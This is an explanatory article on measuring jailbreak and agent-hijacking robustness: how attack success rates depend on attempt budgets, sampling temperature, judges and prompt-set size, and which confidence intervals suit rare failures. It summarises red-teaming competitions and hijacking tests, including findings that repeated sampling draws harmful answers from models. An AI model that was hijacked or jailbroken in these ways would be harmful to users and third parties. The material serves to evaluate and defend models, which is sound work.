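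Ratios are much more informative than differences when attackers can keep trying. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming competition of November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% succeeded against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 333 attempts to break the first model and about 9 to break the second. The ratio of those two numbers is 38, which is also the ratio of the success rates. If the rate for GPT-6.1 Terra fell to 0.03%, attackers would need ten times as many attempts to break it, but the difference between the two models' rates would only rise from 11.1 to 11.4 points. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these numbers are rough, but the ratio does describe how much more work it takes to break the safer model.

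Even so, nobody could work out the 333 or the 9 from the multiple. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the rate itself to judge whether an attacker would succeed in an afternoon. A small rate can also produce many failures when there are many attempts. Gray Swan counted 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts on its competition platform, a rate of only 2.8%.

### Does reporting both settle it?

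Gigerenzer and colleagues observe that anyone who knows two absolute risks can calculate the relative risk, but not the other way round. This is a strong argument for publishing both rates, but a weaker one for publishing only their difference. A difference of 15 points could come from rates of 20% and 5%, a ratio of 4, or from rates of 95% and 80%, a ratio of about 1.2.

Readers can work out both rates from a multiple and a difference, unless the rates are equal. If the multiple is *M* and the difference is *D*, the reference model's rate is *D* / (*M* − 1). For CAISI's jailbreak result, that is 86 / 10.75, or 8%. NIST's announcement gave only a multiple of 12 for agent hijacking. With that multiple, a hypothetical difference of 44 points would mean rates of 48% and 4%, while a hypothetical difference of 5.5 points would mean 6% and 0.5%. Publishing the rates is simpler, but either method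 would supply the missing information.

Reporting both the ratio and the absolute rates would not settle which to emphasize. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, the plan for a study of medical reviews, notes that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug that halves the risk of death than one that lowers it from 2% to 1%, though the two descriptions can refer to the same effect. A company that knows this can publish both but put the ratio in the headline and the rates deep in the document.

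Mixing relative and absolute figures is worse. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a leaflet on hormone replacement therapy that gave the benefit as a relative reduction in colorectal cancer (up to 50%) and the harm as an absolute increase in breast cancer (0.6%). The therapy caused more cancers than it prevented, but 60 of 80 women who read the leaflet concluded the opposite. An AI developer could mislead readers in the same way by announcing "90% fewer jailbreaks" alongside "a rise of only 2 points" in hijacking. Reporting both formats helps only if every result appears in both.

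People also perceive a smaller risk when they see the baseline before the increase, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009), a randomised trial on decisions about statins, suggests that natural frequencies, or plain counts of people, are probably the best way to present a treatment's effects. CAISI's result might then read, "Of every 100 malicious requests, the American models answered 8 and R1-0528 answered 94."

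Even with both rates, readers learn less than they would from a medical risk. Women taking the older pill actually faced the risk of 3 in 20,000, but the 94% is a rate among malicious requests to which CAISI had added a jailbreak, and few ordinary conversations include such requests. If one conversation in 10,000 did, R1-0528 would give 94 harmful responses per million conversations and the American models 8. Gigerenzer and colleagues advise patients to check whether a risk comes from a study of people like them. Someone choosing an AI model would likewise have to check whether the test's requests are like the ones the model will receive, which can't be learned from the two rates.

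## The view that many attack success rates cannot be compared at all

A ratio or difference between two attack success rates is meaningful only if both rates measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that in jailbreak research they often don't, whether the comparison is between models or between attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better has to assume that future patients will respond as these did, and that three-year survival is a good enough measure of "better", whatever the side effects and the cost. Both assumptions may be reasonable. But suppose the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and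 after three years in the other. A larger trial would only give more precise estimates of two different quantities. No competent medical researcher would publish that comparison, but they found its equivalent in well-cited papers on AI safety.

### What an attack success rate estimates

In their framework, three choices determine the estimand, the true quantity that a measured rate estimates. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals is the whole population of harmful requests that the prompt set should represent. The attack conditions include what the attacker knows about the model and how many tries the tester allows.

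A change in any of these changes the quantity being estimated, even if the model stays the same. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the public test suite succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Both figures can be correct because they describe the agent's resistance to different attackers.

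Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, are worth comparing. A two-year survival rate, for example, should not be compared with a three-year one. Measurement validity means that each rate is a good estimate of its estimand. Validity fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's, or if the "harmful" prompts include requests that a safe model may answer. A confidence interval does not account for either problem, because it covers only random sampling error.

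Incoherent comparisons are easy to make because testers use the same name for different quantities. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on 100 requests, and each attack succeeds on a different 20 of them. The tester could report 20%, the rate for the best single attack, or 60%, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues found one paper that used the term "Top-1" for the first kind of rate and another that used it for something like the second. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts the best-single-attack rate as one valid way to describe a threat, but notes that a developer who looks only at that rate may miss requests on which other versions of the attack would succeed.

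### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main case study is a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak method with an older one. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the older one, a ratio of 2.9.

For the older method, they generated a single response to each request and judged it. For their own, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring program then picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on it. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one response in 392 was harmful. If a model had a 1% chance of giving a harmful response to a request on each try, it would do so at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

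The newer method may still be stronger, but these two numbers can't show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. The older method goes through 500 versions of each prompt and uses only the last, so Huang and colleagues could have tried 392 of those versions and counted a success if any of them worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues also re-ran part of the experiment to test whether the settings had made the model less safe or the counting had only made it look that way. They generated 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under each setting. The settings included the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The 13B model's attack success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures when they counted single responses, but it rose with temperature when they counted an attack as successful if any of the 49 responses was harmful.

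At higher temperatures the model became less likely to fail on many requests, but more requests went from almost no chance of failure to a small one. In the single-response average, these changes roughly cancelled out. They don't cancel over 49 tries. A request whose chance of failure rises from zero to 2% goes from never failing to failing at least once 63% of the time, while a request that drops from 60% to 58% still fails practically always. (On the smaller 7B version of the model, the single-response rate did rise more clearly with temperature, so the cancellation isn't a general rule.)

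Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the baseline in a large study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods. Chu and colleagues allowed each method about 50 tries per request but sent the unaltered prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered prompts had a success rate of 0.31, and the best method reached 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached 0.83. Most of the jailbreak methods had scored below 0.6 on this model. With repeated tries for the unaltered prompts, the ratio of the best method's rate to theirs falls from 2.8 to about 1.06. The second figure is approximate because the two teams used different judges.

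Very high temperatures can make a model ramble, and a judge may mistake rambling for compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and used a language model to grade how specific and convincing the answers were. By those grades, Llama gave harmful answers to none of the requests when it answered each one once, and to half of them when it answered each one 100 times. One of the researchers read the responses and put the second figure at about 42%. This informal check suggests that repetition alone draws out harmful answers, and that the effect isn't just an error by the judge.

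### How the attempt budget changes a multiple

These cases compare attack methods, but the arithmetic is the same for models. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing each time someone sends it a harmful request, and that each try is independent of the others. It resists one try with probability 1 − *p* and resists *k* tries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The probability that it fails at least once is therefore

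1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The table applies this to two invented models that fail on 1% and 11% of single tries, whatever the request.

| Tries allowed (*k*) | Safer model | Weaker model | Multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 68.8% | 7.2 | 59 points |
| 25 | 22.2% | 94.6% | 4.3 | 72 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | nearly 100% | 1.6 | 37 points |

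A press release could truthfully report any of these multiples. The multiple falls because the weaker model's attack success rate soon approaches 100% while the safer model's is still rising. Reporting the difference instead would be no less misleading, since it rises from 10 percentage points to 72 and then falls to 37.

The multiple changes less with repeated tries when both models rarely fail. As long as *kp* is small, the formula gives roughly *kp*, so *k* cancels when we divide one model's rate by the other's. With single-try rates of 0.01% and 0.11%, the multiple would fall only from 11 to 10.5 after 100 tries.

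In the opposite case, one model always fails on 1% of the requests, another always fails on 11%, and neither ever fails on its remaining requests. With one try per request, their results match the first row of the table. The rates stay at 1% and 11% with further tries, because a model that doesn't fail on a request the first time never will, so the multiple stays at 11 for any *k*. Someone who has only the overall rates from a single-try test can't tell which case applies, and so can't predict the multiple after ten tries.

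Real models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks hijacked the model 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance on every try, the formula would give 38% for ten tries and 99% for 100. The model must have been nearly immune to some attacks and quite vulnerable to others.

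In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that this spread determines how fast the rate grows. They tried 159 harmful requests 100 times each and used the results to predict the rate after 1,000 tries. Putting each request's observed rate into the formula gave predictions off by 12 percentage points on average, largely because a request that never succeeds in 100 tries is estimated at zero when its true rate might be one in 500. When they estimated the whole spread of rates instead, the average error fell to 1.7 points.

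Differences in failure chances across requests can reverse a ranking as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower success rate after one try had the higher rate by the 15th, and after 1,000 tries it had reached 93% against the other's 75%. The same could happen with two models. If one model always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 2% chance of failing on each try of any request, the first is five times as likely to fail in a single-try test. After 100 tries, the rates are 10% and 87%, so the second is almost nine times as likely to have failed.

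All these calculations also assume that tries are independent, which they often aren't. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, points out that near-copies of one prompt, independent variations and attacks that adapt to the model's responses all produce different curves.

### The same models at two budgets

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, has enough detail to show this on real data. Attackers tried to hijack agents in three settings, with several tries per scenario. Anthropic reported both the share of all tries that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with extended thinking on and extra safeguards off.

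| Setting | Tries per scenario | Successful tries, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Multiple | Scenarios breached, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% and 0.56% | 12.6 | 23 and 13 of 40 | 1.8 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% and 0.54% | 13.2 | 7 and 1 of 14 | 7 |
| Browser use | 10 | 31.5% and 3.70% | 8.5 | 81 and 11 of 129 | 7.4 |

In coding, Opus 4.8 is either 12.6 times or 1.8 times as vulnerable as Opus 5, depending on what one counts, but in browser use the two multiples are close. The number of tries explains part of this difference, and how the failures were spread across scenarios explains the rest. In the browser scenarios where attackers breached a model, about half of their tries succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 43% against Opus 5. That resembles the case of requests that always fail or never do. In the 13 coding scenarios where they breached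 Opus 5, fewer than 2% of the tries succeeded, so a test that allowed only a few tries would have missed most of those weaknesses.

The attackers in the coding test had also practised on an earlier set of models. If that set included Opus 4.8, they had developed their attacks against one of the two models and reused them on the other, so the two success rates would also differ in what they measure.

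On a separate benchmark of hijacking attacks, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one try and 20.0% within 15 tries. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. Anthropic reported that Sol was "10 times as likely" to be successfully attacked, which is the ratio within 15 tries. With one try the ratio is about 15.5, but it could be anywhere from 12 to 21 because the 0.2% is rounded. A reader who mistakenly divided Sol's rate within 15 tries by Opus 5's rate with one try would get 100, and one who divided Sol's rate with one try by Opus 5's rate within 15 would get 1.6.

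To compare rates, readers need to know how successes were counted as well as the value of *k*. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all *k* tries succeed, in order to find attacks that work reliably, so rates fall as *k* rises. Under this rule, the invented models with single-try rates of 1% and 11% would have two-try rates of 0.01% and 1.21%, and the second rate would be 121 times the first. Under the usual rule, which needs only one success, it would be 10.4 times the first.

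Enkrypt AI reported an attack success rate 11 times as high for DeepSeek-R1 as for o1 (45% versus about 4%), but did not state how many tries each request was given. If these were single-try rates and every request were equally likely to succeed against a given model, ten tries would reduce the multiple to about 3. If the rates came from ten tries, the single-try multiple would be about 14 under the same assumption.

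### CAISI's 25 attempts

CAISI measured the effect of repetition on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. It chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%, and the rates for individual tasks changed significantly.

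Dividing the second figure by the first would make the agent seem 1.4 times as easy to hijack, even though both figures describe the same agent. The larger budget also lowers the highest possible ratio of another agent's success rate to this agent's, from 1.75 in the single-try test to 1.25 in the repeated one, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

The rise to 80% is also smaller than it would be if every attack had a 57% chance on each try, because 25 tries would then almost always include a success. The remaining 20% means that the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time, so the overall 57% describes few individual attacks well.

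CAISI concluded that repeated tests may be more realistic where attackers can easily try again. But Anthropic notes in its system card that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they mean to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An attacker who can send only one email to a company's agent succeeds at something like the single-try rate, while someone who has downloaded an open model can try as often as they like. No single number of attempts represents both attackers, so a tester has to say which one the ratio describes.

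### Do shared protocols make rankings usable?

An obvious response to these problems is to test every model in the same way. If the prompts, attacks, budget and judge are identical, the measurements may be imperfect, but they are imperfect for every model, so the ranking of the models should still be informative.

A large public competition provides evidence that some attack success rates can be compared. Gray Swan invited people to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and an attack counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers and their partners then tried the successful attacks on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten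 the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. That pattern would be unlikely if the ranking were arbitrary. CAISI concluded that such comparisons can help people choose models for agents.

Nguyen and colleagues' results also favour this view, at least on how the models rank. They ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the responses in three ways: with a program that looked for refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a language model that graded the content. The table averages each model's rates over the eight attacks.

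| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Multiple, Vicuna against Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% | 1.9 |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Language model | 10% | 23% | 47% | 4.7 |

The order of the models is the same in every row, while the multiple more than doubles in the last. The order of the attacks was much less stable. One attack went from first place under two of the judges to last under the third. On Vicuna, another attack led a rival by 64% to 32% and then trailed it by 16% to 66% after Nguyen and colleagues changed how many responses each could use. (They also changed how one of the attacks searched for prompts, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.)

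Chouldechova and colleagues reply that "standardization of the experimental setup is not enough". In their example, a developer trains a new version of a model on data that happens to include the test. The evaluator runs the same test on both versions, but the new version's score no longer measures the same thing. They add that identical procedures aren't always necessary. Comparing how much toxic speech a system produces in English and in French requires one definition of toxic speech but different prompts for each language.

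This reply refutes the claim that a shared protocol guarantees a valid comparison. It doesn't show that rankings from shared protocols are usually wrong, and a ranking can still be correct despite considerable error when the gap is large. For example, CAISI reported jailbreak rates of 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American models. For the two to be equally unsafe under that attack, the judge would have to be wrong about at least 43% of the responses from one side or the other. The order is therefore reliable, even though the ratio of about 12 would change with the attack budget.

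A ranking also survives any change of budget if one model is at least as likely as the other to fail on every request, because the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, rises with *p*. Others can check this if testers publish the number of failures for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without such records, a comparison often cannot be repaired afterwards.

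Unequal budgets can still support a ranking if they put the winner at a disadvantage. Anthropic pointed out that a single try against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 tries against Opus 5 (2.0%). More tries can only raise a model's rate, so Opus 5 must be more robust on that benchmark at any equal budget from one try to 15. In the comparison between 0.89 and 0.31, the extra tries favored the winner, so the comparison proves little.

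Comparisons between figures that companies publish separately rarely meet any of these conditions. In June 2026 VentureBeat described how four developers reported on hijacking. Anthropic tested agents in four settings and gave results for several attempt budgets. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Meta used a public set of 97 tasks, and Google had published no benchmark of this kind for its Gemini 3 models. A ratio of one company's rate to another's would have no common attack, budget or judge behind it. Even within its own benchmark, Anthropic marked the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because that model had been included in the competition that supplied the attacks.

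## Rare failures and small prompt sets

Even if two models face the same prompts, attacks, attempt budget and judge, chance affects how often each fails. Suppose model A fails on 11 of 100 harmful prompts and the reference model fails on 1. The ratio is 11 and the difference is 10 percentage points. The ratio depends heavily on the reference model's single failure, which a tester might not see again if they repeated the experiment.

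### One changed verdict

If the judge had flagged one more of the reference model's responses, the multiple would have been 5.5 and the difference 9 points. If it had flagged one fewer, the multiple would have been undefined and the difference 11 points. Changing the verdict on one of model A's responses would affect the multiple much less, moving it to 10 or 12.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a model may answer a request it refused the first time, so verdicts change easily. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. The table shows how likely it is to fail a given number of times in 100 prompts, and what the tester would report if model A's count stayed at 11.

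| Reference model's failures | Chance | Multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | undefined | 11 points |
| 1 | 37% | 11 | 10 points |
| 2 | 18% | 5.5 | 9 points |
| 3 | 6% | 3.7 | 8 points |
| 4 or more | 2% | 2.75 or less | 7 points or less |

A single observed failure is also compatible with much higher true failure rates. A reference model with a true rate of 2% has a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 prompts, and one with a true rate of 4% has a 9% chance.

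*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* lists several ways to deal with a reference group with no events, including reporting only the risk difference, using Bayesian methods and applying a continuity correction. A well-known correction, proposed by the statistician John Gart in 1966, adds one half to each cell of the table of failures and non-failures. If model A fails 11 times in 100 and the reference model never does, the corrected rates are 11.5/101 and 0.5/101, and their ratio is 23.

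That 23 depends mostly on the choice to add one half. With the same data, adding 1 to every cell would give a ratio of 12, and adding 0.1 would give 111. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, excluded the method of adding one half from their comparison because half an event has no clear probabilistic meaning. They also cite earlier work showing that the resulting interval is sensitive to the size of the added term.

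They object just as strongly to treating a zero as no evidence. If a fall in complications from 10% to 1% can be strong evidence for a treatment, it would be strange for a fall from 10% to 0% to count for less. The weakness is in the calculation, so they suggest putting the group without events in the numerator, which makes the ratio zero instead of infinite, and then working out how large the true ratio could be.

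One of their examples is close to this case, with no events among 100 people in one group and 10 among 100 in the other. The last column of the table shows their intervals inverted, so that they describe how many times more likely the event is in the second group.

| Method | 95% interval for the ratio | The same interval as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every cell | 0.012 to 0.69 | 1.4 to 83 |
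| Change one non-event to an event | 0.013 to 0.77 | 1.3 to 77 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.002 to 0.41 | 2.5 to about 500 |

The methods agree fairly well on the lower limit but differ widely on the upper one, which the data hardly constrain. A tester who saw ten failures from one model and none from the other could therefore say that the first is probably at least 1.3 times as likely to fail, but could not justify a specific ratio.

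### The margin of error on a multiple

A ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so its errors are lopsided. Statisticians therefore calculate its confidence interval on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio becomes a difference.

If model A fails on *a* of *n* prompts, its measured rate *p* = *a*/*n* has a variance of about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A small change in *p* changes log *p* by that amount divided by *p*, so the variance of log *p* is the variance of *p* divided by *p*²:

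(1 − *p*)/(*np*) = 1/*a* − 1/*n*.

The same goes for the reference model, which fails on *b* of *m* prompts. The log of the multiple is one log rate minus the other. If the two results are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the log of the multiple is

√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*).

*An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* derives the same formula for medical studies. For 11 failures against 1, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.081 + 0.990), or about 1.035, on the log scale. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.03, in each direction. This corresponds to dividing and multiplying the ratio of 11 by 7.6, which gives an interval from about 1.4 to 84.

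The reference model's single failure contributes 0.990 of the total variance of 1.071, or 92%, because the variance depends mainly on 1/*a* and 1/*b*, and 1/1 is much larger than 1/11. Testing model A on more prompts would barely narrow the interval. If it failed on 110 of 1,000 prompts, the interval would still run from 1.6 to 78. If the reference model failed on 10 of 1,000 instead, the interval would shrink to between 4.8 and 25.

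For the difference, a common choice is the Newcombe interval. It starts from a separate interval for each rate, the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would put the observed one within 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson intervals are 6.3% to 18.6% for model A and 0.2% to 5.4% for the reference model. The next step is to combine the distances from each observed rate to the ends of its interval, a method that *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* applies to a measure of how well medical tests work. The difference is smallest if model A's true rate is lower than observed and the reference model's is higher, so the lower limit is

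10 − √(4.75² + 4.45²) = 3.5 points,

and the upper limit is

10 + √(7.63² + 0.82²) = 17.7 points.

The interval for the difference is also wide, with an upper limit five times the lower one, but the upper limit for the multiple is 58 times its lower limit. The difference is steadier because the measured rate of a rare outcome varies little in absolute terms. Under the simple variance formula, the reference model accounts for 9% of the variance of the difference, compared with 92% for the log of the multiple.

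The interval of 1.4 to 84 is doubtful. Möller and Ahrenfeldt note that the approximation behind it generally needs at least 5 or 10 counts in every cell, and the reference model has only one failure. A Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives about 1.8 to 50. As in the example with no events, the choice of method changes the upper limit far more than the lower one.

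Enkrypt AI did not disclose how many prompts it used to get its ratio of 11 (45% against about 4%). The same ratio would have a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 with 100 prompts and about 8 to 15 with 1,000.

### Zero failures, and fifty out of fifty

A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes all *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use the "rule of three", which takes 3/*n* as the highest rate reasonably compatible with zero failures. After 100 prompts without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 3%. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 malicious hacking requests, and a model that passed all 30 could still have a true failure rate of about 10%.

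*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also tells reviewers to check any report that a drug had no serious side effects by finding out how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Safety testers who report no failures should similarly be asked how strong their attacks were and how many prompts they used.

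The same reasoning applies to a model that always fails. Cisco drew its 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and DeepSeek-R1 failed on every one. The textbook interval for a rate is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* = 1, this interval has zero width, even though 50 prompts leave some uncertainty. The Wilson interval has a lower limit of 50/(50 + 1.96²), or about 93%, so R1 might have resisted two dozen or so requests on the full set of 400.

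Cisco tested the models at temperature 0, which makes their answers as repeatable as possible. This removes most of the random variation in how a model answers a given prompt, but the results still depend on which 50 prompts the researchers happened to draw.

Another method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the same lower limit of 93%. When all *N* results agree, its lower limit is 0.025<sup>1/*N*</sup>. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, uses this formula to show that it takes at least six unanimous results to establish a true rate above one half.

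R1's 100% attack success rate drew attention, but Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly. Futurism's *deepseek failed every security test* reported a rate of 96% for Llama, which is 48 successful attacks out of 50. The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 13 points, so the test doesn't show which model was safer.

The comparison with OpenAI's o1-preview is much clearer, since the multiple of 3.8 has an interval of about 2.4 to 6.1. Cisco used half as many prompts as in the example of 11 failures against 1, yet its multiple is far more precise because the reference model failed 13 times. (The formula treats R1's rate of 100% as exact, so the true uncertainty is slightly larger.)

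### How many prompts a precise multiple needs

The safer model's failures account for most of the error, so testers can calculate how many of them they need. Suppose they want to estimate an 11-fold ratio to within a factor of two, giving an interval from 5.5 to 22. Then 1.96 standard errors must equal log 2, or 0.693, so the variance must be 0.125. If the reference model fails *b* times and model A fails 11*b* times, the variance is roughly 1/*b* + 1/(11*b*), or 1.09/*b*. The reference model must therefore fail about nine times.

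| Precision of an 11-fold multiple | Failures needed in the safer model | Prompts per model if it fails on 1% | Prompts per model if it fails on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 (5.5 to 22) | about 9 | about 900 | about 9,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 (7.3 to 16.5) | about 25 | about 2,500 | about 25,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.2 (9.2 to 13.2) | about 125 | about 12,500 | about 125,000 |

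These are averages, and a single test can produce fewer failures. A model with a true rate of 1% will fail five times or fewer in about one out of nine tests of 900 prompts. Testers could avoid this by drawing prompts at random until the safer model has failed nine times.

Testers could also divide their requests unevenly between the models. If they have 1,800 requests and send 900 to each model, they can estimate the ratio of attack success rates to within a factor of 1.97. If they instead send 1,400 to the safer model and a random 400 of those same prompts to the other, the factor falls to 1.81. This gain is modest, and they can then compare the two models directly on only 400 prompts.

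Running the prompts may cost little (Cisco put the total cost of its assessment at less than $50), but finding enough of them is harder. HarmBench has only 400, so a model that fails on 1% of them fails four times. If another model failed on 44, it would have 11 times as many failures, but the confidence interval for that ratio would run from 4 to 30, and HarmBench has no more prompts with which to narrow it.

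Larger prompt sets also produce too few failures as models improve, because each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many prompts to produce the same number of failures. A model that just earns the top grade on MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark fails on 12 of 12,000 prompts. That is enough for a rough overall ratio, but not for a ratio within each of the 12 hazard categories, which average about one failure each.

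Reporting the difference still requires large samples. If the models' true rates are 1.1% and 0.1%, a test with 900 prompts measures the 1-point difference with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. That may be precise enough for a buyer who would ignore any difference smaller than 2 points, but not for someone worried about a rare and catastrophic failure.

### Which intervals hold up in simulations

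The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. This approximation can be poor when there are few prompts or the rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, one failure in 100 prompts gives an interval of about −1% to 3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The lower limit is also negative for two or three failures in 100.

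Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often such intervals miss the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then calculated intervals by several methods and measured the share of each method's intervals that contained the true rate, which statisticians call coverage. They repeated the procedure five times.

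With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did badly. If a model never fails, every resample contains no failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

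Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models. With small samples, textbook intervals for the difference had coverage far below the target. For the odds ratio, the standard method based on Fisher's exact test guarantees enough coverage but gave very wide intervals. With 10 questions, 17% of them were infinitely wide, and with 100 questions, 1.9% were. Bayesian intervals did well for both the difference and the odds ratio.

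The 1.9% figure would be much higher in a typical safety comparison. The simulated models' rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so few were near zero. A reference model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of never failing in 100 prompts, and when that happens the odds ratio has no upper limit.

In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues tested whether their results depended on this even spread of success rates. They tried models that were mostly good or mostly bad, as well as fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The pattern was much the same for the fixed rates, but with the uneven spreads, their Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide for small samples because the prior still treated every rate as equally likely. Even the highest fixed rate, 95%, corresponds to a failure rate of 5%, and safer models often fail on 1% of prompts or fewer.

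If the true rate is 1% and there are 100 prompts, direct calculation shows that the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mainly because the interval has no width when the model fails on none of the prompts. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time, which is much closer to the intended 95%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more extreme rates, using 12 pass rates from 2% to 98% and 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of rate and sample size. The results informed evalstats, a free software package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals, which is how often they contained the true rate. Jeffreys intervals are Bayesian intervals that start by assuming rates near 0% and 100% are slightly more likely.

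| Test items | Textbook | Bootstrap | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Worst single case | 16.6% | 16.6% | 90.8% | 89.0% |

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and recommends Wilson intervals over Jeffreys intervals mainly to stay within one school of statistics. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead of simulated ones, Wilson intervals had 95.8% coverage and bootstrap intervals had 91.0%.

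To compare models that answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for how often the models succeed or fail together. Arawjo criticises this method for deteriorating beyond about 125 items, and prefers an older interval by Bonett and Price, which adjusts the counts slightly before applying a textbook formula. In Arawjo's simulations with up to 100 items, the Bayesian method had a worst coverage of 89.0%, against 91.7% for Bonett and Price, and took about 80 times as long to compute.

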